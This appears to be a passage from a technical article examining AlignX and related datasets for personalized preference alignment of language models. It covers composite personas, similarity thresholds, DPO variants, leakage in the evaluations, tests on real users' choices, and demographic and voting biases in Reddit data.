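The reader who prefers C is disagreeable, wants short answers, likes humour and dislikes science. The dislike of science has little support, because C gives no evidence about science. The comparison produces a negative direction only because C's score of 2 is lower than the other reply's 3. This could happen often, since the list has 43 subjects and most replies are about one or two of them. A negative direction can therefore mean that the preferred reply opposes something or that it doesn't mention it.

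### Why the reversed pair is just as valid

Swapping the two replies reverses every direction that isn't neutral. In the example, the swap produces a friendly reader who likes science, wants detail and has less taste for jokes. That reader should prefer B, so the reversed pair is as valid as the original. The random draw makes the two orders equally likely. With three clusters of two replies, there are 24 equally likely ways to choose a winner from one cluster and a loser from another.

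The effect on training is easiest to see if a model sees both versions without a persona. Let $g$ be the reward gap by which B leads C. The two losses add up to:

$$-\log\sigma(g) - \log\sigma(-g)$$

This sum is lowest at $g = 0$, where the model rates the replies equally. Once each version has its own persona, the model can learn a positive gap for the friendly reader and a negative one for the reader who likes jokes. It must then learn which reply to prefer from the persona alone.

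This is an advantage over votes for teaching a model to follow different tastes. Reply C loses every pair with B when votes decide the label, but here it wins half of them. A model also can't do well by always choosing the longer or more helpful reply, as long as both orders remain equally common after the later steps.

The drawback is that the procedure cancels out quality along with popularity. If a reply to the gardener recommended watering the seedlings with bleach, it could still become the preferred one. The 90 traits include concern for helpfulness and truthfulness, so the reader matched to that reply might be indifferent to both, which few people asking for gardening advice are. ComPRed's filters remove some poor replies, and the smaller datasets in AlignX favor replies that meet general standards, but the basic procedure sets no minimum quality.

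### Assembling a reader from strangers

After choosing a pair, Li and colleagues build a persona for it. Each persona has at least one of three possible parts.

The first part is a set of 16 past replies. For a reader who prefers C, the procedure picks other posts at random and finds the reply to each whose trait labels are most similar to C's. It might find a wisecrack about mortgages, a curt answer about a broken boiler and a joke about a film. The procedure adds a reply to the set if the reply is similar enough to C and the set as a whole points in a suitable direction.

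When a reply isn't paired with another, its direction on each trait depends on how its level compares with the middle level, 2. Levels above 2 count as positive, levels below 2 as negative, and 2 as neutral. Reply F, for example, would be negative on detail, positive on humour and neutral on the other two traits. A majority vote across the 16 replies then decides the set's direction on each trait.

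The second part is a set of 16 past choices, which are pairs that the same procedure made from other posts. Each has a post, a chosen reply that must resemble C, and a rejected reply that must resemble B. Nobody made these choices, since the procedure picked the winners at random.

The third part is a short written portrait of someone who would be likely to prefer one reply and dislike the other. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct generates it from the post and both replies, and may add subjects that the person likes or dislikes.

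The portrait can go well beyond the evidence. Li and colleagues give the model a worked example in which a woman complains that people blame her student debt for her decision not to have children. The preferred reply objects to treating young people as the problem when they are trying to find decent jobs and leave their parents' homes. The other reply is mostly about the cost of childcare and housing. The sample portrait describes the person who prefers the first reply as the ambitious male founder of a technology startup, although neither reply mentions a startup.

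The description also differs from the other two parts because the model writes it after seeing the replies the reader is supposed to choose between. It can therefore contain hints about the preferred reply that a real person's self-description would not. The past replies and choices come from other posts, so they can reveal less about which reply is preferred.

Because Li and colleagues discard usernames, the 16 past replies and 16 past choices (each a pair of replies) given for one "user" may contain the words of 48 different people. They are combined with a model's description of a person who doesn't exist. The training prompt still introduces the past replies with "This person has commented on some posts". To save computing time, training uses at most four past replies and four past choices per example, but these can still come from 12 people.

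Such a composite also lacks the variety of a real person's replies. If the person who wrote C once wrote a long, patient reply about a sick dog, a search for replies that resemble C would leave it out. Models trained on AlignX therefore learn from composites that are probably more consistent than real users.

Li and colleagues count 1,210,986 different combinations of preference directions in AlignX, which helps to explain the million users in their title. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later method for personalizing answers, also treats each AlignX example as a distinct user. The count shows that the combinations vary, but it doesn't show that they represent a million different people. Changing the direction on a single trait creates a new combination, and 90 traits with three directions each allow about $3^{90}$, or $9 \times 10^{42}$, combinations, so even random labels would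 produce very few repeats.

Builders can make a persona from one person's writing if they know which texts that person wrote. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) used two million posts from the social network Bluesky. A language model extracted interests and other attributes from each of a person's posts, removed duplicates and contradictions, and condensed the rest into a short biography. The preferences were still guesses, because a language model predicted what each person would like and the researchers trained on its predictions.

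They compared these biographies with personas that a language model had invented. In 13 of 15 tests on films, books and news, training with the biographies gave better predictions of real people's tastes. This suggests that human writing is a better starting point than pure invention. But composites also contain human writing, so the result doesn't show whether it matters that all the writing in a biography comes from one person. A direct test would use the same Bluesky posts to build two sets of biographies, one that groups posts by person and one that combines posts from matched strangers.

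### What it takes to match

AlignX measures the similarity of two replies with the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers. For lists $u$ and $v$, this is:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists place by place and adds up the results. Both lists have a 1 in the same place only when the replies have the same level on a trait, so the total is the number of matching traits, $m$. Each list contains 90 ones, so its length is $\sqrt{90}$, and the two lengths multiply to 90. The formula therefore reduces to:

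$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{m}{90}$$

The cosine is the share of traits on which the two replies have the same level. Li and colleagues require a value above 0.6. Since 54 matches give exactly 0.6, two replies need at least 55 and may differ on as many as 35 traits. In the four-trait example, C and F match on three traits and score 0.75, while C and A match on two and score 0.5. F would pass the threshold, but it can't join C's persona because both reply to the same post.

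The threshold of 55 out of 90 is easier to meet than it sounds, because two replies also match on a trait when neither gives any evidence about it. Suppose one reply gives evidence about 15 traits and another about 15 different ones. The two have no revealed trait in common, but they match on the remaining 60, so their similarity is 60/90, or 0.67, and they pass.

If each of two replies gives no evidence on 73 of the 90 traits, they must share that label on at least $73 + 73 - 90 = 56$ traits, so they pass the threshold whatever their other labels are. A nine-word reply such as A probably reveals nothing about most of the 43 subjects, let alone a need for order or a habit of saving money. For short replies, passing the threshold may therefore mostly show that both are short.

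One remedy would be to represent a trait without evidence as three zeros instead of putting a 1 in the middle place. Traits that neither reply reveals would then add nothing to the similarity, and the two replies in the example would score 0 instead of 0.67. The threshold would also need to change, since few pairs of replies would share most of the traits they reveal.

Li and colleagues add a second requirement, which they call preference consistency. On at least one trait, the chosen pair and every part of the persona must have the same direction, either positive or negative. For the reader who prefers C, for example, the past replies, past choices and description might all point towards humour.

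Neutral directions don't count, so a persona can't pass by matching only on traits where its parts are neutral. But two parts can easily agree on one trait by chance. Suppose a pair has a non-neutral direction on ten traits, and a set of past replies points one way on a random tenth of all traits and the opposite way on another tenth. The chance that they agree on at least one of the ten is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. All three parts are less likely to agree on the same trait, although the model makes agreement more likely by writing the description to fit the pair.

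The formal definition doesn't limit disagreement on the other traits, so a persona could share the taste for humour and still favour long, friendly answers. Li and colleagues' appendix adds that the items in a persona must not contradict the pair's overall direction. If this applied to every trait, it would remove the conflict over length and friendliness, but it would also exclude any item that contradicted the pair on even one of the 90 traits.

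Overlapping traits weaken both tests. A reply about physics may match another on science, on knowledge and on a preferred knowledge area, so one interest is counted three times. The directions for a "need for abasement", which means submitting to others, and a "need for aggression" correlate at 0.86 across the dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that both may reflect one underlying trait. The labelling model may instead be responding to hostile or extreme language in general, in which case each label adds little information to the other.

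### Training with the persona in the prompt

Li and colleagues train models on AlignX in two ways, both based on DPO. The simpler one, in-context alignment, puts the persona in the prompt along with the post. The model receives the past replies, past choices and description as text and has to infer the person's preferences from them.

If $p$ is the persona, the shift from the reference model for a reply $y$ is now:

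$$\Delta_\theta(y \mid x, p) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, p) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, p)$$

The loss for one example has the same form as before:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ICA}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w \mid x, p) - \Delta_\theta(y_l \mid x, p)]\big)$$

DPO still works because both replies share the added text, as they do with the subreddit's name in ComPO. But a persona may contain several whole threads, far more text than the few tokens of a subreddit's name. Li and colleagues allow up to 8,192 tokens per example. They start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, set $\beta$ to 0.1 and train for one pass over the data.

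In-context alignment preserves details that a list of traits cannot. For example, the model can learn that someone's past replies always give measurements in metric units. It can also learn patterns unrelated to taste, such as a subject that happens to appear in both the persona and the preferred reply. With composite personas, it may also learn from details that belong to different people.

### Training with a list of preferences

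The second method, preference-bridged alignment, converts the persona into a list of preferences and gives the model only that list. When the model is in use, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct labels the directions in each item of the persona as positive (1), neutral (0.5) or negative (0). The method then averages these values for each trait. An average above an upper threshold becomes a positive preference, one below a lower threshold becomes negative, and anything in between is neutral.

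Suppose four past replies are positive, positive, neutral and negative on science. Their average is $(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625$. If the thresholds were 0.6 and 0.4, the list would include a liking for science. Fixed rules then turn the preferences into text and leave out neutral traits. The description of the reader who prefers C might be "Low Agreeableness, Concise communication style, Likes humour, Dislikes science", which goes in the prompt with the post.

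With $\tilde{p}$ for this list, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PBA}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w \mid x, \tilde{p}) - \Delta_\theta(y_l \mid x, \tilde{p})]\big)$$

Only the text that describes the reader has changed, but this changes what the model has to learn. In in-context alignment, the model has to infer a taste and write to suit it. In preference-bridged alignment, the labelling model infers the taste, so the trained model only has to write to suit it. A person can also read the list and correct mistakes, such as the unfounded dislike of science. Labelling takes about 16 seconds for a persona with eight items, compared with 10 seconds for a single trait.

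The method assumes that the list captures everything relevant in the persona and that a person's preferences don't depend on the post. If someone has strong preferences that vary by subject, averaging can hide them. For example, someone who wants short answers about gardening and long ones about taxes might have two positive and two negative items on detail. The average is 0.5, the same as for someone with four neutral items, who may have no preference, so the list would omit detail for both.

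*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) acknowledges this limit. It treats simple averaging as enough when a method ignores context and the strength of people's ratings. Otherwise, a model has to learn from data how a person's preferences vary. AlignX could help with this only to a limited extent, because its composites don't show how one person's tastes change between subjects.

A fixed list also loses any taste it doesn't include. Li, Zhong and Kamalloo found no improvement on one task where they had to compress the biographies into fixed categories, and attribute this to lost information. Chen, Liu and colleagues replace the list with a short summary in ordinary language. One model reads the evidence about a user and writes the summary, and a second uses it to answer. They train the first model with reinforcement learning, rewarding summaries that help the second distinguish preferred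 answers from less preferred ones. The first model can work from AlignX's persona texts or from the 90 directions.

Their version of DPO makes one important change, which is that the reference model doesn't see the summary. With a summary $z$, the shift becomes:

$$\Delta_\theta(y \mid x, z) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If the answering model is still identical to the reference model and both see the summary, every shift is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however good the summary is. If only the answering model sees it, a summary that makes the preferred answer relatively more likely lowers the loss. Chen, Liu and colleagues can therefore train the summaries first, without changing the answering model.

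They tested this on ELIX, a dataset of explanations for readers at five levels of education. The trained summaries averaged 53 tokens, compared with 3,175 for the raw evidence. An automatic judge preferred answers based on these summaries to answers without personalization 64% of the time. With the raw evidence in the prompt instead, the figure was 49%, so the raw evidence gave no benefit. Untrained summaries of about 80 tokens did no better, at 48%, which suggests that the gain came from the content of the trained summaries, not their brevity.

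Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried writing a new summary for each prompt instead of one per user, and found that it added little. This gives some support to the assumption that preferences don't depend on the post. However, on ELIX and two of their other datasets, they evaluated answers against an assigned persona, so these tests may not reveal tastes that change with the subject.

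## Checking the labels and what the trained model has learned

Nobody knows whether any reader of the gardening thread would have picked reply C over reply B. Li and colleagues attribute that preference to a hypothetical reader constructed from strangers' replies, so they have no recorded choice to compare with a trained model's. They could still check whether the trait labels fit the replies and how well the model performs on new pairs, including some that real people chose between.

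### Whether the labels fit the replies

Li and colleagues asked four people to label the preference directions in 500 randomly chosen examples. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's labels matched the people's consensus 85.07% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 90.37% of the time. When GPT-4 relabelled another 100 examples, its labels matched 84.78% of the original directions, so the choice of labelling model doesn't seem to matter much.

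This tests whether the description of a pair is accurate, not whether anyone holds the preference it describes. Annotators who read B and C can confirm that C is blunter, shorter and funnier than B without preferring C themselves or knowing anyone who does.

Even as a test of description, 85% agreement may be less impressive than it sounds, because most directions are neutral. The error rates that Li and colleagues give for inferred preferences imply that roughly four in five directions in their test data are neutral. If the 500 examples are similar and the agreement covers all 90 traits, someone who marked every trait neutral without reading the examples would have matched about 80% of the labels. Agreement on the non-neutral labels alone would be more informative.

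Labels for similar traits should also agree with each other. For a later experiment, Li and colleagues added two traits, humour and pragmatism, which they considered new because neither had a correlation above 0.1 with any of the original 90. But those 90 already included humour as an interest tag. A taste for witty answers is not quite the same as an interest in humour, but one would expect a stronger correlation between them, so one of the labels may not measure what its name suggests.

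Four people also rated 500 of the written descriptions on qualities such as how well they fit the evidence. The average rating was 8.82 out of 10. Descriptions score well if they follow closely from the two replies, but this closeness becomes a problem when the same descriptions are used as test material.

When the reader is a composite of several people, an inferred trait cannot be checked against a single person's record. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) ran this kind of check on chatbot conversations in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. They had a language model list lasting attributes of each user, then asked annotators whether the conversations supported each attribute. Annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the attributes when the conversations came from real users instead of synthetic datasets.

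The most common fault was overgeneralization, such as concluding from one translation request that a user is learning French. The annotators agreed only modestly on what counted as a fault (0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, the result suggests that audits on tidy, constructed users make trait labelling look easier than it is.

### Held-out pairs made by the same procedure

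The next check uses 3,716 examples that Li and colleagues built in the same way as AlignX but kept out of training. They count the model as right if training has moved it further towards the preferred reply than towards the other:

$$\Delta_\theta(y_w) > \Delta_\theta(y_l)$$

Guessing would score 50%. A model can be scored as right without being likely to write the preferred reply. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for B is 20 higher than for C, and the trained model is given a persona that likes jokes and so prefers C. If the trained model's gap is only 15, it counts as right because the gap has shrunk, but it is still far more likely to write B than C.

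The table gives accuracy by the kind of evidence in the persona. The first two columns of results are for the eight-billion-parameter models that Li and colleagues trained on the full data. The last column is for a three-billion-parameter model that Chen, Liu and colleagues, who developed POPI, trained on 7% of AlignX with the persona text in the prompt.

| Evidence about the reader | Persona text, 8B model | List of preferences, 8B model | Persona text, 3B model |
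|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 91.44% | 88.46% | 92.51% |
| Past replies | 59.63% | 57.83% | 57.36% |
| Past choices | 58.48% | 59.66% | 55.95% |
| Mixture of the three | 75.19% | 71.10% | 74.60% |

Both groups find that models do very well with a written description but only somewhat better than guessing with past replies or choices. With POPI's short summaries, the fine-tuned 3B model still scored 90.44% from descriptions but only 54.45% from past replies and 52.51% from past choices. When Chen, Liu and colleagues trained only the summaries and left the answering model as it was, the scores from past replies and past choices were 50.92% and 50.22%, within the margin of error of random guessing.

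The most likely cause is leakage, where the test material reveals the answer. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote each description after seeing both replies, so for C against B, it might describe an impatient joker bored by botany. A model that reads this and then compares the two replies is mostly matching them to a paraphrase of the label, which past replies and choices do not contain.

The same language model also wrote the descriptions for both training and testing. Fine-tuning raised the 3B model's score with descriptions from 58.27% to 92.51%. Some of that gain must come from learning to use descriptions at all, but some may come from learning how the model that wrote them turns a reply into a description.

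Leakage may not explain the whole gap. A short description is clearer than four old comments about mortgages and boilers. A composite's past replies also need to share only one non-neutral direction with the target pair, so even a perfect reader of those replies might not get far above 59%. A builder could test this by having a model write the descriptions from the past choices alone, without seeing the target pair. Clarity would be the better explanation if accuracy stayed near 90%, and leakage would be if it fell towards 59%.

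More evidence helps a little. Li and colleagues' models trained on 7% of the data scored about 54% with two past items, and the list-based model reached 59.31% with 16. But the score of 75.19% for mixed evidence is a poor guide to how well a model would serve someone who has left only comments and choices, because it averages an easy test with two hard ones.

### Inferring a taste and acting on it

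The method that gives the model a list of preferences allows a further check, which is to replace the inferred list with the correct one. Accuracy on mixed evidence was 71.10% with inferred preferences and 91.36% with the directions taken from the pair's own labels. Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is inferring preferences, not acting on them.

The labelling model finds 87% of the positive directions and 83% of the negative ones, but only 36% of the positives and 42% of the negatives it lists are correct. If positive and negative directions are equally common, a typical test pair has a direction on about 16 of the 90 traits. The labelling model finds about 13 of these in the persona, but its list has about 35 entries. A wish for short answers may therefore be listed with about 20 supposed preferences that have no bearing on the choice.

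The gap of 20 points overstates what better inference could achieve, though. The correct list comes from comparing the two replies in the test pair, so it reveals how they differ and which one was preferred. For C against B, the list would include a liking for short answers and jokes. The written descriptions leak the answer in the same way. Nobody could reconstruct that list from a person's past behaviour alone, and some of the surplus entries may be real tastes that don't distinguish these two replies.

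Other work supports the narrower claim that inference leaves room for improvement. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) describes a model trained to write out a user's preferences from their history. The model reached 75.03% on AlignX, compared with 65.03% for a version without reinforcement learning.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a test with 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question comes with criteria for what the user wants in an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. A judge model given the criteria agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the pairs. Reward models given neither the criteria nor the user's history did much worse, scoring at most 75.94% in any of the three subject areas.

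Adding the raw history to the prompt lowered accuracy. When a small model first turned the history into likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose higher than with no history at all. Gemini wrote the answers from the criteria, which again accounts for part of the contrast.

A score of 75.94% without any knowledge of the user also means that something other than personal taste separates the answers. Ma and colleagues suggest that personal criteria overlap with what most people want, and their human ratings support this. For helpfulness, the less preferred answers averaged 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5, depending on the subject, and the preferred ones averaged 4.89 to 4.95 or slightly higher.

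### Reversing the preference

A model that has learned to follow a persona should change its answer when the persona changes. To test this, Li and colleagues took the models trained on 7% of the data and reversed the preferences in both the persona and the test pair. For example, a reader whose past choices favoured jokes over advice now favours advice over jokes, and the right answer changes from C to B. They recorded how often each model was right after the reversal and how often it switched its ranking.

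| Model | Accuracy on AlignX pairs | Switched ranking | Accuracy on P-SOUPS | Switched ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, not trained on AlignX | 49.41% | 3.23% | 47.51% | 14.71% |
| Trained with persona text | 52.29% | 37.16% | 79.54% | 59.97% |
| Trained with a list of preferences | 57.19% | 51.10% | 73.03% | 60.73% |

Models without AlignX training rank the two replies in nearly the same way whichever persona is supposed to be reading. The trained models' rankings do change with the persona, so these models cannot have learned only one fixed standard for a good reply.

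But the switching rate has to be read together with accuracy, because a model that answered at random would switch half of the time. On AlignX pairs, the list-based model switches about that often and is right 57% of the time, so it often reacts to the persona in the wrong direction. The results are much stronger on P-SOUPS, a separate benchmark, but it covers only three broad preferences, such as whether an answer should suit an expert or a beginner, and four past choices can make one of those fairly obvious.

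ComPO's test with random subreddit names used the same principle, but a full reversal is harder because the model must now prefer the reply it should have rejected before.

### Choices that real people made

The readers described so far have been composites, whereas PRISM consists of choices that identifiable people made between chatbot answers. Li and colleagues tested their models on 868 of these choices, using the same person's other choices as the persona. Accuracy fell from 76.69% for the model trained with persona text on 7% of AlignX to 68.17% for the same kind of model trained on all of it. On AlignX's own mixed test, accuracy rose from 70.88% to 75.19% with the same increase in data.

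More training on composites therefore improved the model's results on composites but worsened its results on real people. With 868 pairs, the margin of error is about three points, so the drop of 8.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. After the drop, the model was little better than Mistral 7B, which scored 66.86% without any AlignX training. Li and colleagues think the model fitted patterns specific to the dataset. The list-based model improved on PRISM, from 52.43% to 55.86%, but never did well.

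GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, two much larger general-purpose models, scored 83.33% and 83.67%. They named the answer they predicted the person would prefer, whereas the smaller models' scores depend on how far training had shifted their probabilities. The scores are therefore not directly comparable, but a model can do well on this test without AlignX training.

A model may not need much personalization to pick the preferred answer. Li and colleagues read through the PRISM pairs and found that most preferences reflected common values, such as a wish for a friendlier or more empathetic answer, which a model could predict without knowing who was choosing. The persona might also have made the task too easy, because it contained all of the person's other pairs. Any from the same conversation as the test pair could show which answers that person had already favoured there.

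Two papers from 2026 compare results on PRISM and Arena with and without a persona. *EpiPersona* separates the data by user and by conversation, so the model is tested on people it did not see in training and on conversations that are not in their histories. On PRISM, a judge model was right 56.30% of the time without a persona and 59.38% with the best one. On Arena, its accuracy was 64.36% without a persona and 66.07% with the best one, a difference well within the margin of error.

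In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a version of PRISM that earlier researchers had filtered for hard cases where personal taste should matter. An ordinary reward model, trained on everyone's choices without information about who made them, scored 63.27%. Their personalized model, which writes a persona and scoring criteria for each question, scored 65.32%. It reached 68.06% when they combined many such attempts with scores based on similar users. On Arena, the gain without this combining was larger, from 67.21% to 72.68%.

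On PRISM, the personalized model beat guessing by 15.3 points, but a model that had no information about the person also beat guessing, by 13.3 points. Without that baseline, all 15.3 points would have seemed to come from personalization.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also split their PRISM results into 50 groups of users with similar preferences. Accuracy ranged from 58.06% to 75.08%, but the average across groups, 65.21%, was almost the same as across individual choices, so the model was not just doing well on the largest groups. The median group had only 105 examples, and chance alone would typically move the accuracy of a group that size by four or five points, which is about as much as the groups typically differed from the average.

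### Swapping in someone else's history

Another common check is to replace the user's history with a different user's and measure how far accuracy falls. Accuracy should fall if the persona matters, but a randomly chosen user differs from the original in subject as well as taste, and the change of subject may lower accuracy too. For example, pairing a gardener's question with comments about mortgages may lower accuracy even if the model has learned nothing about the gardener's preferences.

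Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured how much this matters. Their model sorted news articles into 15 categories, using six earlier articles from a user's history as evidence. They replaced that history with increasingly similar ones, including composites assembled from other users' articles to match the original in category and content.

| History given to the model | Accuracy | Lead of the user's own history |
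|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Composite matched on category and content | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| None, with a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 points |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| None, with a model trained on histories | 74.5% | 4.8 points |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |

Replacing a user's own history with a random one lowered the score by ten points, but replacing it with a good composite lowered it by less than one. Category labels without any article text reproduced 86% of the gap between the user's own history and a random one, so most of the apparent personalization came from knowing which subjects came up.

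The two rows without a history show why the baseline needs its own training. A model that has learned to rely on histories does badly without one, so using it as the baseline makes the history look twice as valuable as it is.

The result also depends on which users are tested. When Romanova and colleagues tested on people whose histories had appeared in training, a user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points. For new people, the lead was only 0.65 points, which was within the margin of error. The model may partly have learned to recognize particular users and recall what was usually associated with them.

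Sorting news depends on subject much more than choosing between two replies does, so these proportions may not apply to preference pairs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the individual user's preferences mattered more. When they scored PRISM answers using only the preferences of eight similar users, accuracy dropped from 65.32% to 57.65%. But their model, too, was trained to use the user's own history, and the news experiment suggests that this exaggerates the loss.

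Romanova and colleagues used composites that resemble AlignX's, and they came close to testing whether it matters that all the writing in a persona comes from one person. For news categories, it hardly mattered. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on composites, but it also means that a high score on such data need not reflect anything about individuals.

A difference in subject can also affect results with real histories. In *EpiPersona*, two earlier methods lost 14 and 18 points when the current conversation had little in common with the user's past ones, while the paper's own method lost about four.

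### What people think of the answers

Users see the replies a model writes, which are harder to score than its rankings of existing replies. Li and colleagues had four annotators read a persona, then compare answers from the team's models with answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The annotators preferred the model trained with persona text 45.91% of the time and Llama 37.70%, and called the rest ties. They preferred the list-based model 50.00% of the time and Llama 40.20%.

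These leads are modest, and it would take roughly 360 comparisons to distinguish a ten-point lead from chance. Excluding ties, GPT-4 as a judge chose the first model over Llama in 60.14% of cases, compared with 54.9% for the annotators. For the second model, the figures were 51.82% and 55.4%.

The annotators were also guessing what a composite reader would like. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) separates two kinds of human test. In the first, participants play a persona, and in the second, they choose by their own taste. A model that does well only in the first test has learned to satisfy a description of a person rather than people's own preferences. The paper treats the second test as harder because people's own preferences vary more.

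Zhang, Liu and August give a reason not to rely on judge models instead. In 54.6% of cases, people found answers personalized to a real user's attributes no better than generic ones, while language models acting as judges gave the personalized answers inflated scores. The models also rated 20% to 40% more attributes as relevant to a question than people did. A judge model that checks for signs of the persona may score an answer higher for mentioning the user's job or hobbies, even where a person would find this pointless.

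Accuracy on pairs also doesn't guarantee better answers. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, then compared the models' ranking on this task with their ranking on the benchmark. The correlation was 0.26, and it rose to 0.37 when they used the reward models to train a language model instead. Both correlations were higher than those for two older benchmarks, but with only six models, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance.

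### A procedure for a new dataset

Someone who has made preference pairs from a forum could test the pairs, and a model trained on them, in the following order. The early steps need few resources and can show that the later ones aren't worth running yet.

1. Have several people label a few hundred pairs without seeing the existing labels. Report agreement separately for positive, negative and neutral directions, and compare it with the agreement from marking everything neutral.
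2. Check what the author of each persona could see. If a person or a model wrote a description after reading the target pair, rewrite it from other threads only. Remove past choices that share a post or a reply with the test pair.
3. Train a second model on the same pairs without personas. Its accuracy is the baseline, because it shows how far general quality, length and popular taste can go. Simply deleting the persona from the first model's prompt doesn't give the same information.
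4. Shuffle the personas among the test pairs, first at random and then among people who discuss the same subjects. Only the second kind of shuffle says much about taste. Where the data allow it, reverse the past choices as well, and report accuracy along with the rate of switching.
5. Test on real people who are absent from the training data, using choices they made themselves. For forum data, these could be accepted answers on Stack Exchange or deltas on r/ChangeMyView, from posters with enough of them to leave some for the persona.
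6. Report results separately for descriptions, past replies and past choices, and for groups of users. An average over persona types can hide a leak in one of them.
7. Ask the same people to compare the model's new answers with those of the model trained without personas, without telling them which is which.

Step 5 is the hardest for forum data because most people make only a few choices and the gains are small. If the models with and without personas differ on a fifth of the test pairs, it takes about 1,900 pairs to tell a gain of two percentage points from chance, and more if many of the pairs come from the same people.

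## Biases of forum data compared with data from annotators and chat users

Testing a model on people's votes or choices can't reveal a bias that those people share with the people who produced the training data. Forum data have several such biases, and so do the alternative datasets, in which people choose between answers written by language models.

The alternatives to forum data differ mainly in who chooses the better answer. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the better of two answers. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), several annotators judged each pair. PRISM and Community Alignment contain choices by people in several countries and record who made each one. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers.

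Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, compared SHP with all of these except HelpSteer3. They converted the two answers in each pair into lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network then found 32 recurring differences in each dataset, of which about four apply to any one pair, and a language model described each difference in words. They estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of winning against an answer of the same length. They left out questions with a single correct answer, so the results are mostly about tone, style and values. The results are also correlations, so jokes, for example, may win votes partly because the people who make them write well in other ways.

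### Who posts and votes

Reddit's American users are disproportionately young, male, college-educated and Democratic. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), a survey of 5,022 US adults, 26% said they used Reddit, up from 18% in 2021. The share was about 40% among college graduates and 15% among people with a high school education or less. Democrats were more likely to use the site than Republicans. According to Search Engine Journal, Pew found that 37% of men and 15% of women used Reddit, as did 48% of adults under 30 and 6% of those aged 65 or over. Since there are about as many women as men in the population, roughly seven in ten American users are men.

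These figures cover one country and the whole site. SHP's creators say on Hugging Face that they have no figures for individual subreddits, and members of a gardening forum may be older and more often female than those of r/AskEngineers. The effect on the data also depends on the question. Seedlings need light regardless of who votes, but the advice that gets the most votes in a parenting thread may depend on how many voters have children.

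PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment has 15,000 from five (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*). PRISM therefore averages 20 people per country, enough to include views that Reddit may lack but too few to show what people in a country prefer. Community Alignment averages 3,000 per country, though Movva and colleagues note that 75% of its annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Arena's votes come from whoever visits the site rather than from a recruited sample.

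### Readers who never vote

Only people with a Reddit account can vote, and many readers who have one may not bother. Voters' tastes may differ from those of other readers, because enthusiasm may affect who votes. Suppose 1,000 people read the gardening thread, of whom 700 prefer reply B's advice and 300 prefer reply C's joke. If 5% of the first group and 20% of the second upvote their favourite, B gets 35 upvotes and C gets 60, although most readers preferred the advice. SHP doesn't include the number of readers, so a builder can't correct for this.

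Recruited annotators judge every pair they receive, which removes this problem. But they have to answer even when they have no opinion, whereas a forum reader can simply not vote. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't reflect real preferences, because people often make up a preference on the spot or interpret the same question differently. In two datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

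### Visible scores

Reddit users can see how a reply is doing before they vote on it, so early votes may influence later ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social Influence Bias* on a smaller site where users also voted on comments. They randomly gave some new comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone. The added upvote raised a comment's final score by 25% on average, while the added downvote had little effect because later voters tended to correct it.

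*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) describes the first such Reddit experiment, which covered only posts. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested comments as well. For five months, their programs picked a new post and a new comment every two minutes and gave each an upvote, a downvote or nothing, after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the programs recorded the final scores, and the researchers subtracted their own votes. The results cover 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

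An upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average, and a downvote lowered them by 5%. For comments, the pattern was the opposite of what Muchnik and colleagues had found. An upvote had no clear effect on the average score, but a downvote reduced it by 37%. A few very popular comments strongly affect these averages, but the effect of a downvote remained after the researchers excluded the top 1% of scores.

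The two sites rank comments differently, which may explain the contrast. The first site listed them by time, whereas Reddit ranks them partly by score and by default shows only the top 200. An early downvote on Reddit makes a reply look less popular and moves it down the page, where fewer people see it. The experiment can't separate these effects, but both make the final score a worse measure of what readers like.

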